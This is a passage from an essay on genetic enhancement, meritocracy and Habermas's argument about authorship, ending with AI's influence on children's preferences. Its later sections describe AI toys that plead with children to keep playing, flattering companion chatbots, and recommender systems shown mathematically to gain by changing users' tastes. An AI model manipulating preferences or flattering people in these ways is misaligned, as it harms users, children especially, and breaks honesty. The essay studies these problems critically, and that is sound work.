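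Marginal Revolution's *What's wrong with perfection?* (2004), a blog post on Sandel's essay, predicted that parents would choose to have caring children, partly because such children might be more obedient. It also doubted that sympathy would disappear if genes explained everything, since a photograph of a child with birth defects still moves people to help. That doubt seems justified for a sick child, but less so for a healthy adult with poor exam results, whom people already find easier to blame.

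Enhancement would narrow the gap only if someone gave it to those who have least, and the market doesn't do that. A family that can't afford IVF gets nothing from a better polygenic score. Even a free enhancement might favor people who are already ahead. Johnson (2021), in *Enhancing the collectivist critique*, gives the example of a memory enhancement that everybody receives, which would benefit a stock analyst more than a textile factory worker. Yet Johnson criticizes Sandel and others for counting mainly the losses to society. Better memories might make it harder to forgive old wrongs, but they might also increase empathy by helping people remember what others had suffered. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and it probably depends on the enhancement.

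### When software estimates the risk

An insurer can also split a pool without a genetic test, by using a model trained on medical records, shopping and fitness tracker data to separate the 900 from the 100. The same arithmetic applies, except that people can change some of these risks by changing what they do. If a car insurer monitors braking and charges careful drivers less, some drivers will slow down, and everyone may gain from the information. But a woman with a bad heart can't change the family history on which her premium is based.

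European law regulates such models but does not ban them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The category does not cover car and home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and make human oversight possible, and insurers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using them. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

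These duties do not limit the gap between two premiums. An insurer whose model meets all of them could still charge one customer $5,500 and another $500, provided the model's estimates were sound. The EU does more to protect pooling when it forbids insurers to use particular facts. In 2011, its highest court ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices from December 21, 2012. Under a 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, an insurer covering a loan may not use a borrower's past cancer against them once a set period, at most 15 years, has passed since treatment.

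Rules like these require insurers to act as if they don't know certain facts about their customers, and AI makes such rules harder to keep. A model without data on sex or cancer can often predict both from other data. Customers can also use AI to estimate their own risks. If they can act on those estimates but insurers can't, people at low risk will leave, just as Sandel expected. This strengthens the case for compulsory membership, but the woman with the good result could still ask the same question about her $500.

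### A hyper-meritocracy, or the end of one

There are two opposite predictions about what AI will do to the idea that successful people deserve their success. De Luca expects a "hyper-meritocracy", a term the economist Tyler Cowen used in 2013, in which AI removes most good jobs and the few people who still succeed look more exceptional than ever. The new losers would include college graduates, who did what society told them to do. He predicts that they will revolt and turn against both the ideal of meritocracy and the AI industry's leaders.

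First Things' *AI as Liberation* presents nearly the opposite hope. Its example is a young doctor who takes pride in her Ivy League degree and then meets software that reads scans faster than she can. She may lose some prestige, but she could then learn to value herself as one of God's creatures rather than for her diploma. In *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, Matt Bruenig (2026) expresses a similar hope on secular grounds. He argues that physical strength probably counted as merit until machines replaced it, and that intelligence has since taken its place. If AI does to intelligence what calculators did to mental arithmetic, it will be hard for anyone to believe that being clever entitles them to twenty times another person's income. Bruenig admits that people may simply find another marker of merit.

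Bruenig's history supports Sandel's claim that luck partly determines which talents the market prizes. A brilliant programmer didn't choose to be born shortly before companies needed programmers. If a machine causes her salary to collapse, she may learn more about luck from that than from a philosophy book. But her income could fall without making people more equal. Milanović (2026) points out in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, written with Nils Gilman, that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for both wages and income from capital. If AI made their work worthless, they would still own their shares.

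The redistribution experiments support a cautious guess about what would happen next. Many people accept a large gap when they think performance caused it and reduce it when they think luck did. Someone who grows rich because her parents bought shares in the right AI company looks more like a lottery winner than a surgeon does, so the public might be more willing to tax her. But she would have good reason to present her investments as a sign of foresight, and many Americans in the experiment let winners keep their money even without that justification.

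Sandel's own remarks on AI are mostly about work. On a June 2025 podcast, Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), he argued that the abundance the industry promises, with cheap goods and a high income for everyone, could deepen inequality and leave society hollow. He also asked what becomes of people's dignity once their work no longer matters. In March 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu interviewed him about democracy and AI. According to Berggruen Institute's *Michael Sandel Interview in Project Syndicate*, they looked beyond technology and blamed inequality and the dominance of market values for much of the public's disillusionment. At an event that April, covered in Harvard Gazette's *Michael Sandel saw it coming* (2026), he said that young people should learn to work hard at developing their talents and to acknowledge their luck.

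The advice about luck could have come from Sandel's 2004 essay, but the worry about work is different. Suppose a government taxed the owners of AI heavily and paid every unemployed lawyer and truck driver a comfortable income. The rich would then share what they gained by luck, as the desert argument requires, and no one would need to know or hide her risks. Sandel would still object if the lawyer and the truck driver had nothing to do that other people needed.

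## Being the author of one's own life

Even if a country pooled every risk, taxed every windfall and found useful work for everyone, a daughter might still have a complaint against parents who had her genes edited. Suppose Nora's parents want a concert pianist, so they pay a laboratory to edit her DNA while she is an embryo to make her more likely to be musical. No laboratory can do this yet. Nora finds out when she is sixteen, by which time she plays very well but wants to study law.

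Sandel would look mainly at the parents, because he locates the fault in their wish for mastery, not in the child's loss of autonomy. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) starts from the child and fears that someone like Nora could no longer see herself as the "undivided author" of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her.

He objects to the change because other people chose it, to suit their own preferences, before Nora could agree or refuse. If she chose the same change for herself as an adult, he would see little difference from cosmetic surgery. He does not claim that an embryo is a person with full rights, or that human DNA is sacred.

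### The grown and the made

People treat things that grow differently from things they make. A carpenter can cut a plank into whatever shape she wants. A farmer, doctor or traditional animal breeder works with a living thing that regulates itself, and fails if he ignores how it lives. Habermas takes this contrast from Aristotle and thinks it brings with it a kind of respect for living things, which is stronger the closer a species is to our own. Genetic engineers blur the line because they start from a design, as a carpenter does, but still rely on the embryo's own activity.

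This worries Habermas because of how people relate to their bodies. He borrows the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner's distinction between being a body and having one. When Nora runs for a bus, she just runs, without thinking of her legs as things she operates. When a doctor shows her an X-ray of her knee, she looks at her body as a thing she has. Everyone does both, but being a body comes first, and Habermas thinks people rely on it to tell what they do from what happens to them. Once Nora knows about the edit, she may start to see her hands on the keyboard as the laboratory staff did, as equipment that somebody ordered.

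So Habermas wants the body a person starts life with to be "not at our disposal", meaning that no other person may shape it to suit themselves. This requirement falls between Kahane's two kinds of unbidden. It isn't enough for Habermas that Nora's genes are unbidden relative to her, because that is true even of edited genes. But he doesn't need them to be absolutely unbidden, because he wouldn't mind if God had chosen them. God is not Nora's peer, and in the biblical story God makes people free. Her parents will be her peers once she grows up, and Habermas thinks that one peer should not decide another's nature.

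### Birth as a new beginning

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt used the word "natality" for the fact that each birth starts something new. She thought people can act in ways nobody foresaw because each of them was born a newcomer to the world.

Habermas uses her idea to address a puzzle about upbringing. Nora got her language, manners and idea of success from other people, and even her rebellion may follow a pattern she picked up from friends. If other people had shaped everything about her, she would have no reason to think of herself as more than their product. Habermas thinks she needs a starting point that nobody's plans had shaped in order to say that her upbringing happened *to her*. Her birth provides one, because her body continues a natural process that began before anyone brought her up. He calls it "this past before our past", and the edit puts her parents' plan there too.

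Habermas is less sure of this than his critics sometimes suggest. He asks why people shouldn't say "so what?" and get used to designed genes, as they got used to learning from Copernicus that the earth is not the center of the universe and from Darwin that humans descend from other animals. He also admits that Arendt's account doesn't show that a designed person couldn't feel free.

Birth is also an awkward place to draw the line. Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, points out that people influence children before birth and nobody objects. A mother's diet affects the fetus, and some parents play it music in the hope of an advantage. If Nora's parents had played Chopin to the womb, she would hardly think her life was not her own. Habermas could move the line back to conception, but his argument would then rely on the randomness of genes rather than on birth.

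### The harm to authorship and the harm to equality

Habermas accepts that nobody writes her own life from nothing. He follows the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who described an ethical person as "his own editor". Such a person looks back at a life largely shaped by other people and accidents, regrets some of it, decides what to continue and takes responsibility for the result. If Nora's parents chose some of her genes to steer her toward the piano, she may feel that she shares the editing with them. Habermas compares the designer to a fellow player who makes one move and then never appears on the field, so the child can't oppose him there.

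The harm to equality concerns Nora's relation to her parents. Habermas says that a designed person, like Nora, can't "draw up a design for its designer", and no later change in her or her parents' circumstances will alter this. He thinks modern morality assumes that no person depends irreversibly on another. A servant and a master could in principle have been in each other's place, and we find oppression scandalous partly because we know that things could be different.

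Children never beget their parents either, but Habermas answers that ordinary begetting determines only that a child exists, whereas a designer determines some of what she will be like. He also does not think a democratic vote could repair the relationship. A law requiring parents to give their children certain talents would impose the state's goals on private lives, and a law merely allowing it would still leave each couple to make the choice alone.

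This part of the argument seems weaker than the part about authorship. Even if Nora's parents had never used a laboratory, she couldn't exchange roles with them, since she can't bring them up from infancy. But a child's dependence usually ends, and Nora's could too. At thirty she can outvote her parents, refuse their advice and perhaps manage their money when they are old. In *Ruptured formalism*, Kavoulakos even asks, without pursuing the question, whether psychoanalysis leaves equality with one's parents as a reasonable goal.

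The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected that other people would have no trouble treating a designed person as an equal, just as they have none with people conceived by IVF. Habermas agrees, but his concern is how Nora values herself. If the harm lies there, her equality is in danger only if she stops feeling that she is the author of her own life. If the edit doesn't bother her, she keeps both her equality and her sense of authorship.

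### What a child can answer

Habermas answers those who liken genetic enhancement to tutors and tennis camps by arguing that upbringing involves reasons in a way that genetic editing does not.

Suppose Nora's parents had conceived her in the ordinary way and merely pushed her to practice. They would have praised her, scolded her and told her she would thank them one day. At five she can't judge whether this is true, but her parents are giving her reasons, and as she grows up she can ask whether they were good ones. She can argue, and her parents may apologize. If she still feels guilty whenever she misses a day's practice, she may come to understand why, perhaps with a therapist, and the guilt may weaken. Habermas concludes that the expectations parents express in bringing up a child are always "contestable".

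Habermas calls the genetic program "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". Nora didn't exist when her parents had her genes edited, so they couldn't try to persuade her, and arguing with them now won't change her cells.

This contrast combines whether Nora can contest an influence with whether she can reverse it, and she can sometimes do one without the other. If her parents moved the family from Kraków to Toronto when she was two, she can debate their reasons for the rest of her life, but she can't get back a Polish childhood. A habit of humming that she picked up from her father involves no reasons to debate, but she might lose it in a month.

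Nora can contest the edit in one sense. Habermas says that a designed person may demand to know why the designer chose one talent over another, and her parents could explain the edit as fully as the piano lessons. But winning the argument wouldn't undo the edit. So Habermas's case against editing depends more on reversibility than his emphasis on communication suggests.

Later technology might remove that difference. Pugh cites Nick Bostrom's reply to Habermas that our descendants will probably have better technology than we do and could use it to frustrate our designs. If Nora could switch off the edit at eighteen, she could respond to her parents in a way that Habermas thought impossible. Pugh finds this only partly reassuring, because Nora would still have spent years in a body she felt at odds with. She might not dare tell her parents, especially if they had paid a great deal for the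 edit, and the most controlling parents would be the least willing to let a younger child reverse it.

### What Habermas concedes

If Nora loves the piano, Habermas has no complaint on her behalf. He says a child can take up her parents' aim as her own, and it then makes no fundamental difference whether they expressed it through family life or through her genes. In many families, the children gladly continue a tradition of medicine or farming. His argument concerns what he calls dissonant cases, in which the child rejects the aim, and he thinks nobody can rule these out in advance.

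Habermas's argument is therefore about risk, but he never says how much risk is too much. Ordinary parents also risk having a child who hates their plans for her. If one edited child in a thousand felt as Habermas fears, and one child in fifty felt that way about her piano lessons, it would be odd to worry only about the editing.

Habermas also concedes that a doctor may treat disease in an embryo if the person it will become could be expected to agree. He thinks the doctor may assume consent for "evils which are unquestionably extreme". Tay-Sachs disease, for example, usually kills children before they reach school age, and no one would later resent having been spared it. He even says that strengthening the immune system or prolonging life is consistent with a doctor's goals. By that standard the aging drug that troubled Kass might be acceptable, though one could doubt whether everybody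 would consent to a longer life.

Pugh sees a problem for the argument from natality. If Nora needs genes that nobody chose in order to feel free, then so does a girl whose parents had the gene for Tay-Sachs repaired, since her genes are no longer a matter of chance either. Habermas could reply that the repair imposes no particular idea of a good life, but Pugh points out that health is a value too, and that people disagree about it. Some deaf parents, for example, don't regard deafness as an affliction and wouldn't see an edit restoring their child's hearing as a cure.

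Habermas's better reply is that the girl would consent to the repair. That seems right, but then authorship depends on consent rather than chance. If a cured child can be the author of her life with genes that somebody chose, an edited pianist might be too, provided she would have agreed to the edit.

### Jonas and Feinberg on a child's future

Two earlier philosophers had worried about children whose futures other people had settled too soon. One was Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher and a friend of Arendt's since their student days. According to *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* (Resnik and Vorhaus, 2006), he developed his argument in the early 1970s as an objection to cloning. A clone would grow up after someone with the same genes had already lived. Jonas held that everyone has a right not to know what such a life might suggest about her own, because a person finds out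 who she is by trying things without knowing how they will turn out. A clone of a famous pianist would always be aware of the pianist's life. Jonas thought it didn't matter whether genes settle a person's fate, since the clone and everyone around her would act as if they did.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Some rights belong to adults, but parents can violate them in advance. An infant can't yet walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to walk there. Feinberg wanted parents to send a child into adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible" (quoted in Morar, 2015, *An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas' Argument from Human Nature*). The bioethicist Dena Davis later used the idea to argue against deaf parents deliberately conceiving a deaf child.

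Habermas mentions Feinberg and Jonas in a footnote, but his argument differs from theirs. Suppose the edit gave Nora perfect pitch and took nothing away. Feinberg would have no obvious objection, because she could still become a lawyer and could now also tune a piano by ear. Jonas would object only if she or others thought they knew how her life would go. Habermas could still object that her parents gave her the ability for a purpose she doesn't share.

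An open future is also hard to measure. Resnik and Vorhaus ask how anyone can tell which of two possible futures is more open, and whether closing off some choices is sometimes good. Four hours of piano a day rule out competitive swimming, but Nora probably couldn't become a concert pianist if she spent her childhood trying everything for a week. Feinberg's right to an open future works best in cases like the severed legs, where parents remove something useful in almost any life and give the child little in return.

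### Genes do not write lives

Resnik and Vorhaus think that objections based on the child's freedom exaggerate what genes can do. They call a trait strongly determined if at least 95% of people with the gene develop it. Few traits qualify. Even the notorious BRCA mutations fall short, raising a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer from about 13% to somewhere between 36% and 85%. Nora's parents have only improved their odds of having a pianist, because a girl with a "gene for musical talent" might lose her hearing through illness, never come across an instrument, or prefer to be an accountant.

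This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the edit makes Nora a puppet, but Habermas denies thinking so. He writes that his worry holds no matter how little an edit can determine in advance, because "the change would take place in the mind" of someone who learns of it. Morar is unconvinced, noting that Habermas describes children as "programmed" about twenty times in the book and defends himself against the charge of genetic determinism only once.

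Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends Habermas by arguing that his critics have mistaken his question. They take him to be predicting what edited genes will do to a child's character, and object that the biology is wrong. On Wienmeister's reading, Habermas is asking what sort of relationship between parents and children we want. Habermas also holds that a newborn becomes a person only by growing up among people who talk to her, so critics who accuse him of forgetting society have missed much of his argument.

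The defense succeeds against the charge of bad biology, but the biology still matters because Nora's parents are co-authors only to the extent that they contributed. If the edit accounts for a small part of her playing and ten years of practice for the rest, she would be wrong to credit her talent mainly to them. Resnik and Vorhaus suggest that good counseling would teach parents this before they chose. It could also correct the mistake in children, which would probably remove some of the distress Habermas predicts.

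### Why it should matter who chose

Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy, two American philosophers who discussed the argument with Habermas, found it counterintuitive that Nora should care whether her genes came from nature or from a designer. Genes that come by chance limit a person as much as designed ones do. A girl born tone-deaf can't argue with her genes either, and nobody says she has lost authorship of her life. If Nora is free to ignore a natural talent for mathematics, she is also free to ignore a designed talent for music.

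Habermas replies that only a designed talent gives the child somebody to blame. Nora can ask her parents why they gave her an ear for music when a good memory for cases would have served her better, and they took on a responsibility that no parent can properly meet. Habermas quotes Allen Buchanan and his co-authors, who defend enhancement but grant that people might feel differently about "the results of a natural lottery versus the imposed values of our parents".

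A man who can't leave his house because of snow is as stuck as a man whose brother has locked him in, but only the second has been wronged. The brother, however, wants to keep the man from going out, while Nora's parents wanted to give her an ability and left her free to live differently. The comparison supports Habermas best when parents choose a trait to keep a child from living differently, and much less when they only hope she will use it.

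The reply also implies that even an unedited child could hold her parents responsible for her genes, because declining to edit is a decision too, just as declining a ranking is. Habermas accepts this consequence. Wienmeister credits the philosopher Leon-Philip Schäfer with showing that, on this view, the mere possibility of control can trouble every later generation. Parents couldn't spare their daughter by not editing her genes, because she might resent that instead. If this is the harm, only a society that denies all parents the option could prevent it.

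### Piano lessons at three

Some upbringing is nearly as hard to undo as a genetic edit. Champion tennis players and soloists often start at an age when, as Habermas admits, the child can only be drilled and has no real chance to accept or refuse. Even perfect pitch seems to depend partly on training in early childhood. If Nora had ordinary genes but her parents had sat her at the keyboard for hours a day from the age of three, she could criticize them at sixteen, but she couldn't get those years back or undo the way the practice had shaped her brain.

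In his postscript, a reply to critics, Habermas doesn't deny the resemblance. If early drilling is irreversible and pushes a child toward one particular life, he says, we can criticize it on the same grounds as editing. Parents can't defend editing by pointing to a kind of training that is itself open to objection.

This is a fair reply to defenders of enhancement, but it means Habermas can no longer draw a clean line between upbringing and genes, since some training is objectionable and a reversible edit might be acceptable. Wienmeister concedes that the contrast becomes hard to maintain. Habermas must either explain how genes affect a person's view of herself in ways that upbringing does not, which takes him back to speculative biology, or treat both as parental influence and judge them by the same standard. Using one standard seems better because it lets us object to the drilling without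 pretending that it is genetic, and ask the same questions about a genetic edit that we would ask about a piano teacher.

### Feeling less free and being less free

Nora may mistakenly feel that her life is not her own. Her parents' edit doesn't stop her from applying to law school. If the only harm is a false belief, someone could correct it.

Pugh thinks Habermas has an answer. A teenager who quarrels with her parents can leave the house, but Nora can't leave her edited talent behind, so her feeling of being trapped may be harder to overcome. Habermas adds that living as a responsible person requires seeing oneself as responsible. If Nora believes that her choices belong partly to her parents, she may stop taking responsibility for them. He also rejects keeping the edit secret as a remedy. Parents who did so would be deceiving their daughter about an important fact of her life to prevent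 a crisis they had caused.

No one knows how often such a crisis would happen. Morar cites some evidence that choosing a child's sex without a medical reason has not had the effects on children that Habermas expects, but grants that sex selection involves choosing between embryos and the evidence may have little bearing on editing one. Wienmeister asks whether opponents of editing should have to show that it damages a child's sense of freedom, or supporters that it doesn't. Habermas thinks the mere possibility of damage is reason enough for caution. But parents couldn't move house or choose a school if they had to rule out every possible harm first.

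Habermas claims less for his conclusion than for an ordinary moral rule. He grants that he has no "conclusive moral argument" and asks instead whether we want to go on living as people who hold one another responsible as equals. Kavoulakos objects that Habermas presents this way of life as belonging to the human species, when it is the outlook of modern liberal societies. Kavoulakos may be right, but people in those societies who value this way of life can still want to protect it.

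The case is harder when the child feels perfectly free. Suppose Nora's parents had made her docile as well as musical. She would practice without complaint and never think of law. This would not be a dissonant case, since she shares her parents' aim, but it looks worse than the original. Habermas replies in his postscript that the objection still stands if the person can't voice it herself. If so, the harm can't consist only in how she feels. Someone can be less free without feeling it, because others have weakened the ability she would have used to object.

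### Abilities that are useful in any life

An edit for musical talent suggests a career in music, but a better memory would help a pianist, a lawyer or a plumber. Buchanan and his co-authors call such abilities general-purpose means, adapting Rawls's idea of goods that people want whatever their plans. Parents who chose one would not be steering their child toward a particular life, so she would have little to rebel against. Bostrom thinks she would have more autonomy, because such changes would make more lives possible than they ruled out. Kavoulakos points out that if autonomy is what matters, improving people might even be a duty.

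Habermas agrees that the danger is smaller here, but doubts that parents can know what will help. Someone who can't forget may be miserable, and a very clever child may become ruthlessly ambitious or attract envy. He says that even a mild physical handicap might be an advantage. That is possible, but parents could do nothing if they had to be certain it would help. Pugh points out that a bedtime story might conceivably make a child deeply melancholy, but that parents are still right to read one because it will probably do her good.

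Habermas's claim that each person must decide for herself what is good for her is stronger. Parents who read to their daughter can find out what she likes and stop if she dislikes it, but parents who edit an embryo must act before they can learn anything about her. This is a reason to oppose edits with mixed effects, but a much weaker reason to oppose a modest improvement in memory that nearly everyone would welcome. Wienmeister admits that if a community came to see some enhancement as part of a good life, and could expect future people to agree, Habermas would have no compelling argument against it.

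### If Nora had been one of ten embryos

Suppose Nora's parents had instead chosen her, unedited, from ten embryos because she had the highest score for musical ability. The non-identity problem would then weaken her complaint, as it did for the boy with the weak heart.

Ronald Dworkin put a related objection to Habermas, using the choice of a child's sex. Habermas agrees that a boy can't sensibly complain that his parents should have made him a girl, because he would then have been somebody else. But other people may object even where the child can't. Habermas imagines parents who design a person from the ground up, like the Golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend. It would be strange if they escaped criticism only because they had designed every part of the person.

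So Habermas can still criticize the parents, but he can't say they interfered with a person who would otherwise have had a freer life. He criticizes their attitude instead, arguing that they created embryos on the condition that they would keep only one that met their standards. He writes that he is not sure what to think even about severe hereditary disease, where parents may be acting for the child's sake.

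This makes his argument about authorship weaker for selection, which people can already buy, than for editing, which remains in the future. Nora might still find selection more hurtful. Parents who edit an embryo want that child to be musical, while parents who select want whichever child is most musical, so she may wonder whether they would have wanted her without the score. Resnik and Vorhaus note that people who look for a gifted musician as a sperm donor do something similar. Few would say that the children of these people can't lead lives of their own.

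### Four questions for any influence

The objections leave Habermas without a sharp border around genes, but his reasons still help to compare influences. Four questions apply equally to a laboratory, a piano teacher or an AI tutor:

1. Does the influence carry someone's intention for the person?
2. Does it work through reasons that she can weigh, then or later?
3. Can she revise or undo its effects?
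4. Could she and the person influencing her change places?

Here is how they come out for Nora:

| Influence | Intention? | Reasons? | Revisable? | Roles reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent from the natural lottery | No | No | She can leave it unused | Nobody chose it |
| Edited talent | Yes | No | She can leave it unused | No |
| Piano drill from age three | Yes | Few at first | Partly | No, but her dependence ends |
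| Advice from a friend about law school | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccination as a baby | Yes | No | Hardly | No |

A natural talent and an edited one differ only in that someone intended the edited one. Anyone who thinks Nora has a complaint about the edit but not about ordinary luck must believe that intention matters a lot. Her friend may also have strong intentions for her, but Nora can reject her friend's advice and may later give her friend advice in turn.

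The vaccination gets answers as bad as the edit's, yet hardly anyone resents having been vaccinated, so bad answers don't show that an influence is wrong. They show that the person couldn't accept or refuse it at the time and can do little to undo it now, and that whoever chose it needs good grounds for thinking she would agree. Nora's parents could say that nearly everyone is glad not to get measles, but it would be much harder for them to say that nearly everyone is glad their parents meant them to play the piano.

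## AI influence on upbringing and preferences

Software can shape a child for years and adjust to how she responds, whereas a laboratory would have edited Nora's genes only once. This makes software more like a parent than a genetic edit. Habermas thought that children can challenge how their parents shape them, but whether a child can challenge software depends on how a company built it.

Imagine a girl called Iris. At four she has a talking bear that teaches her the alphabet. At fifteen she confides in a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend. All through her childhood a recommender, which is software that predicts what will hold a user's attention, picks videos for her. Habermas's four questions come out like this:

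| System | Intention? | Reasons? | Revisable? | Roles reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking bear at four | Yes, her parents' and the company's | Few she can weigh yet | Partly | No |
| Companion chatbot at fifteen | Yes, the company's | Yes, but perhaps not the real ones | She can stop, though habits may last | No |
| Video recommender | Only to hold her attention | No | She can leave, though tastes may last | No |

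### What Iris can answer

Iris's mother has a reason for making her brush her teeth, and can still give it if Iris asks ten years later. The bear's software can also produce reasons, in simpler words than most parents use and as often as Iris asks, but they may not be the company's reasons for making the bear talk that way. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group that tested AI toys in 2025, reported that some of them acted dismayed when the user wanted to leave. The bear tells Iris it will miss her, but the company may just want her to play longer, and her mother won't know the reason if Iris later asks why the bear pleaded with her.

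Companies can build an AI tutor either to do a child's thinking or to make her do it herself. Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves* compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can carry a rider farther or let her coast. The essay is the founding document of an AI ethics council that the American Enterprise Institute set up in 2026, modeled on the council where Sandel and May served. OpenAI's "study mode", for example, asks a student guiding questions instead of giving her the answer. Habermas has a particular reason to prefer this kind of tutor. A child who works things out herself is also practicing the ability she would need to object to her tutor. If the tutor always supplies the answer, she may be unable to object and never notice, like the docile version of Nora.

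Iris can argue with a companion chatbot all night, but if it agrees with whatever she types, she learns nothing from its agreement. When she argues about her curfew and her father gives in, she learns that she had a good argument, because he has refused on other nights. A flattering chatbot doesn't help her find out whether she is right any more than her genes do, which never reply to her.

Rules for AI companions are new. In November 2025, Character.AI, one of the largest providers, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. Since January 2026, a California law has required operators who know a user is a minor to tell the user that they are talking to a machine and to remind them to take a break at least every three hours. These reminders give Iris a chance to stop, but they don't help her judge the advice she has already received.

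The recommender is closest to what Habermas called mute. Iris can't get a meaningful answer from it about why it showed her a clip. It responds to what she watches rather than what she thinks, so if she stares at a video that upsets her, the software may count that in the video's favor. Still, unlike Nora, who can't change her DNA, Iris can delete the app.

### When serving a taste pays less than changing it

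Software that learns from what people watch has a technical problem, because watching also changes what they like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, and engineers train the system to maximize the total score. The reward function never changes, which amounts to assuming that the user always wants the same things.

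Carroll and colleagues add a second state, θ, for the user's mind. It covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and anything else that affects how she rates what happens. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same clip can get different scores from the same girl at different times. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of her mind, given the present ones and the system's action. Each action therefore changes both the world and the person who will be scoring it.

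Two evenings are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose Iris likes drawing tutorials, and each evening the recommender picks either a tutorial or a clip of celebrity gossip. To keep the example short, suppose that one gossip clip changes her taste for good. She scores the clips like this:

| | Tutorial | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Original taste | 5 | 2 |
| Changed taste | 1 | 10 |

Two tutorials score 5 each, for a total of 10. The first gossip clip scores 2, when Iris is rather bored, and the second scores 10 the next evening, when she has come to like gossip. That makes 12, so a system that has learned to get the highest total will show her gossip. No engineer has to want her taste to change, because changing it raises the total, and a sufficiently good learner will find whatever does that.

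Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error toward a reward) implicitly have this goal, since each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible tastes, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing the user's taste if the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it.

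Stopping the system from planning ahead would prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others, so no single planning length is safe. A system that optimized only for tonight would show Iris the tutorial, which beats gossip by 5 to 2. But it could also favor a misleading headline that gets a click tonight and makes users trust the site less next month, because it wouldn't count that later loss. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait.

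The proof shows what an ideal optimizer would do, but it doesn't establish what today's recommenders do to teenagers. Real tastes change more slowly than Iris's, and a real recommender may never discover the profitable strategy. But the example shows that a company can't rely on good intentions to rule out that strategy.

### Which Iris should be the judge?

In the example, Iris's taste on each evening scores that evening. One could instead let a single Iris score both evenings, which gives different totals:

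| Two evenings | Taste at the time | Earlier taste | Final taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial, tutorial | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Tutorial, gossip | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Gossip, tutorial | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Gossip, gossip | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Iris's earlier taste favors two tutorials, which seems right. But if we replace the tutorials with cartoons and the gossip with novels, and keep every number the same, the earlier Iris wants cartoons forever and would stop anyone from teaching her to love reading. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about their own examples. A different story with the same mathematics can turn objectionable influence into welcome influence, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which it is. This matters especially for children, because so much of education is changing what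 a child likes.

Judging a system's influence by a person's earlier preferences can also keep that person in a bad situation. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who would rate each conspiracy theory at −100 before he believes in them but at +100 afterward. If Bob is already a believer when he starts using the system, judging by his preferences at that point means feeding him theories indefinitely, and drawing him back in if he ever loses interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his earlier ambition would keep encouraging him to write as he grew more miserable.

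Judging by the later self is worse for Iris. Gossip now wins by 20 to 10, and it would win even if there were only one evening. Any influence passes this test if it makes the person approve of it afterward. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots comes close to using this test, because human raters judge a reply after they have read it. If flattery or a confident tone wins them over, training rewards it.

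That leaves the reflective self, meaning Iris as she would be if she knew the facts and had thought clearly about them. But nobody can consult that Iris. Her mother, the company and Iris at forty might each describe her differently, so somebody has to decide whose description the software will use. Even a correct description might not be enough, because acting on it could turn Iris into someone who no longer agrees with it, as happened to Derek.

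Carroll and colleagues propose a rule about as cautious as the one Habermas gives doctors who treat an embryo. A system may influence a person only if every self she could become would rate the result at least as highly as having no system at all. The rule protects Bob, but only by having the system do nothing for him. They compared eight possible goals in all, and each one either permitted influence that people would object to or risked making the system nearly useless. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and most parents do the same for their children.

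### Preferences with layers

Later work has questioned whether one θ can represent everything a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and lasting values. At eleven at night, Iris may want another clip, plan to get up at seven, and think of herself as an artist. A recommender that learns from her viewing picks up mostly her momentary wants.

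Kanwal and Tran also collect evidence that people construct their preferences partly by acting on them. After choosing between two things, people tend to like the chosen one more, especially when their preferences were weak or uncertain. If that is right, children should be easier to shape than adults, because fewer of their preferences are settled. Even asking Iris what she likes may influence her, since people's answers depend on how a question is framed.

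Kanwal and Tran want AI developers to govern how people's preferences develop, instead of satisfying preferences as they stand. Changes in a person's values should be coherent, grounded in true beliefs and free of manipulation, and she should endorse them on reflection. These are sensible things to hope for, but giving a company the task of securing them is alarming, because a firm that regulated the growth of a child's values would have a more detailed plan for her than Nora's parents ever had. If the same software has also shaped how she reflects, her endorsement, like that of the later self, is partly a product of the influence it is supposed to judge.

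*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, modeling how closely AI follows people's values as conditions change. It points out that personalized assistants aim at the preferences they currently infer, so they miss changes in the user or in society. If millions of children learned from such assistants, lock-in would affect more than one girl's taste in videos. Assistants that kept leading children back to what people already liked would also work against the new beginnings Arendt wrote about.

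### How far a conversation moves people

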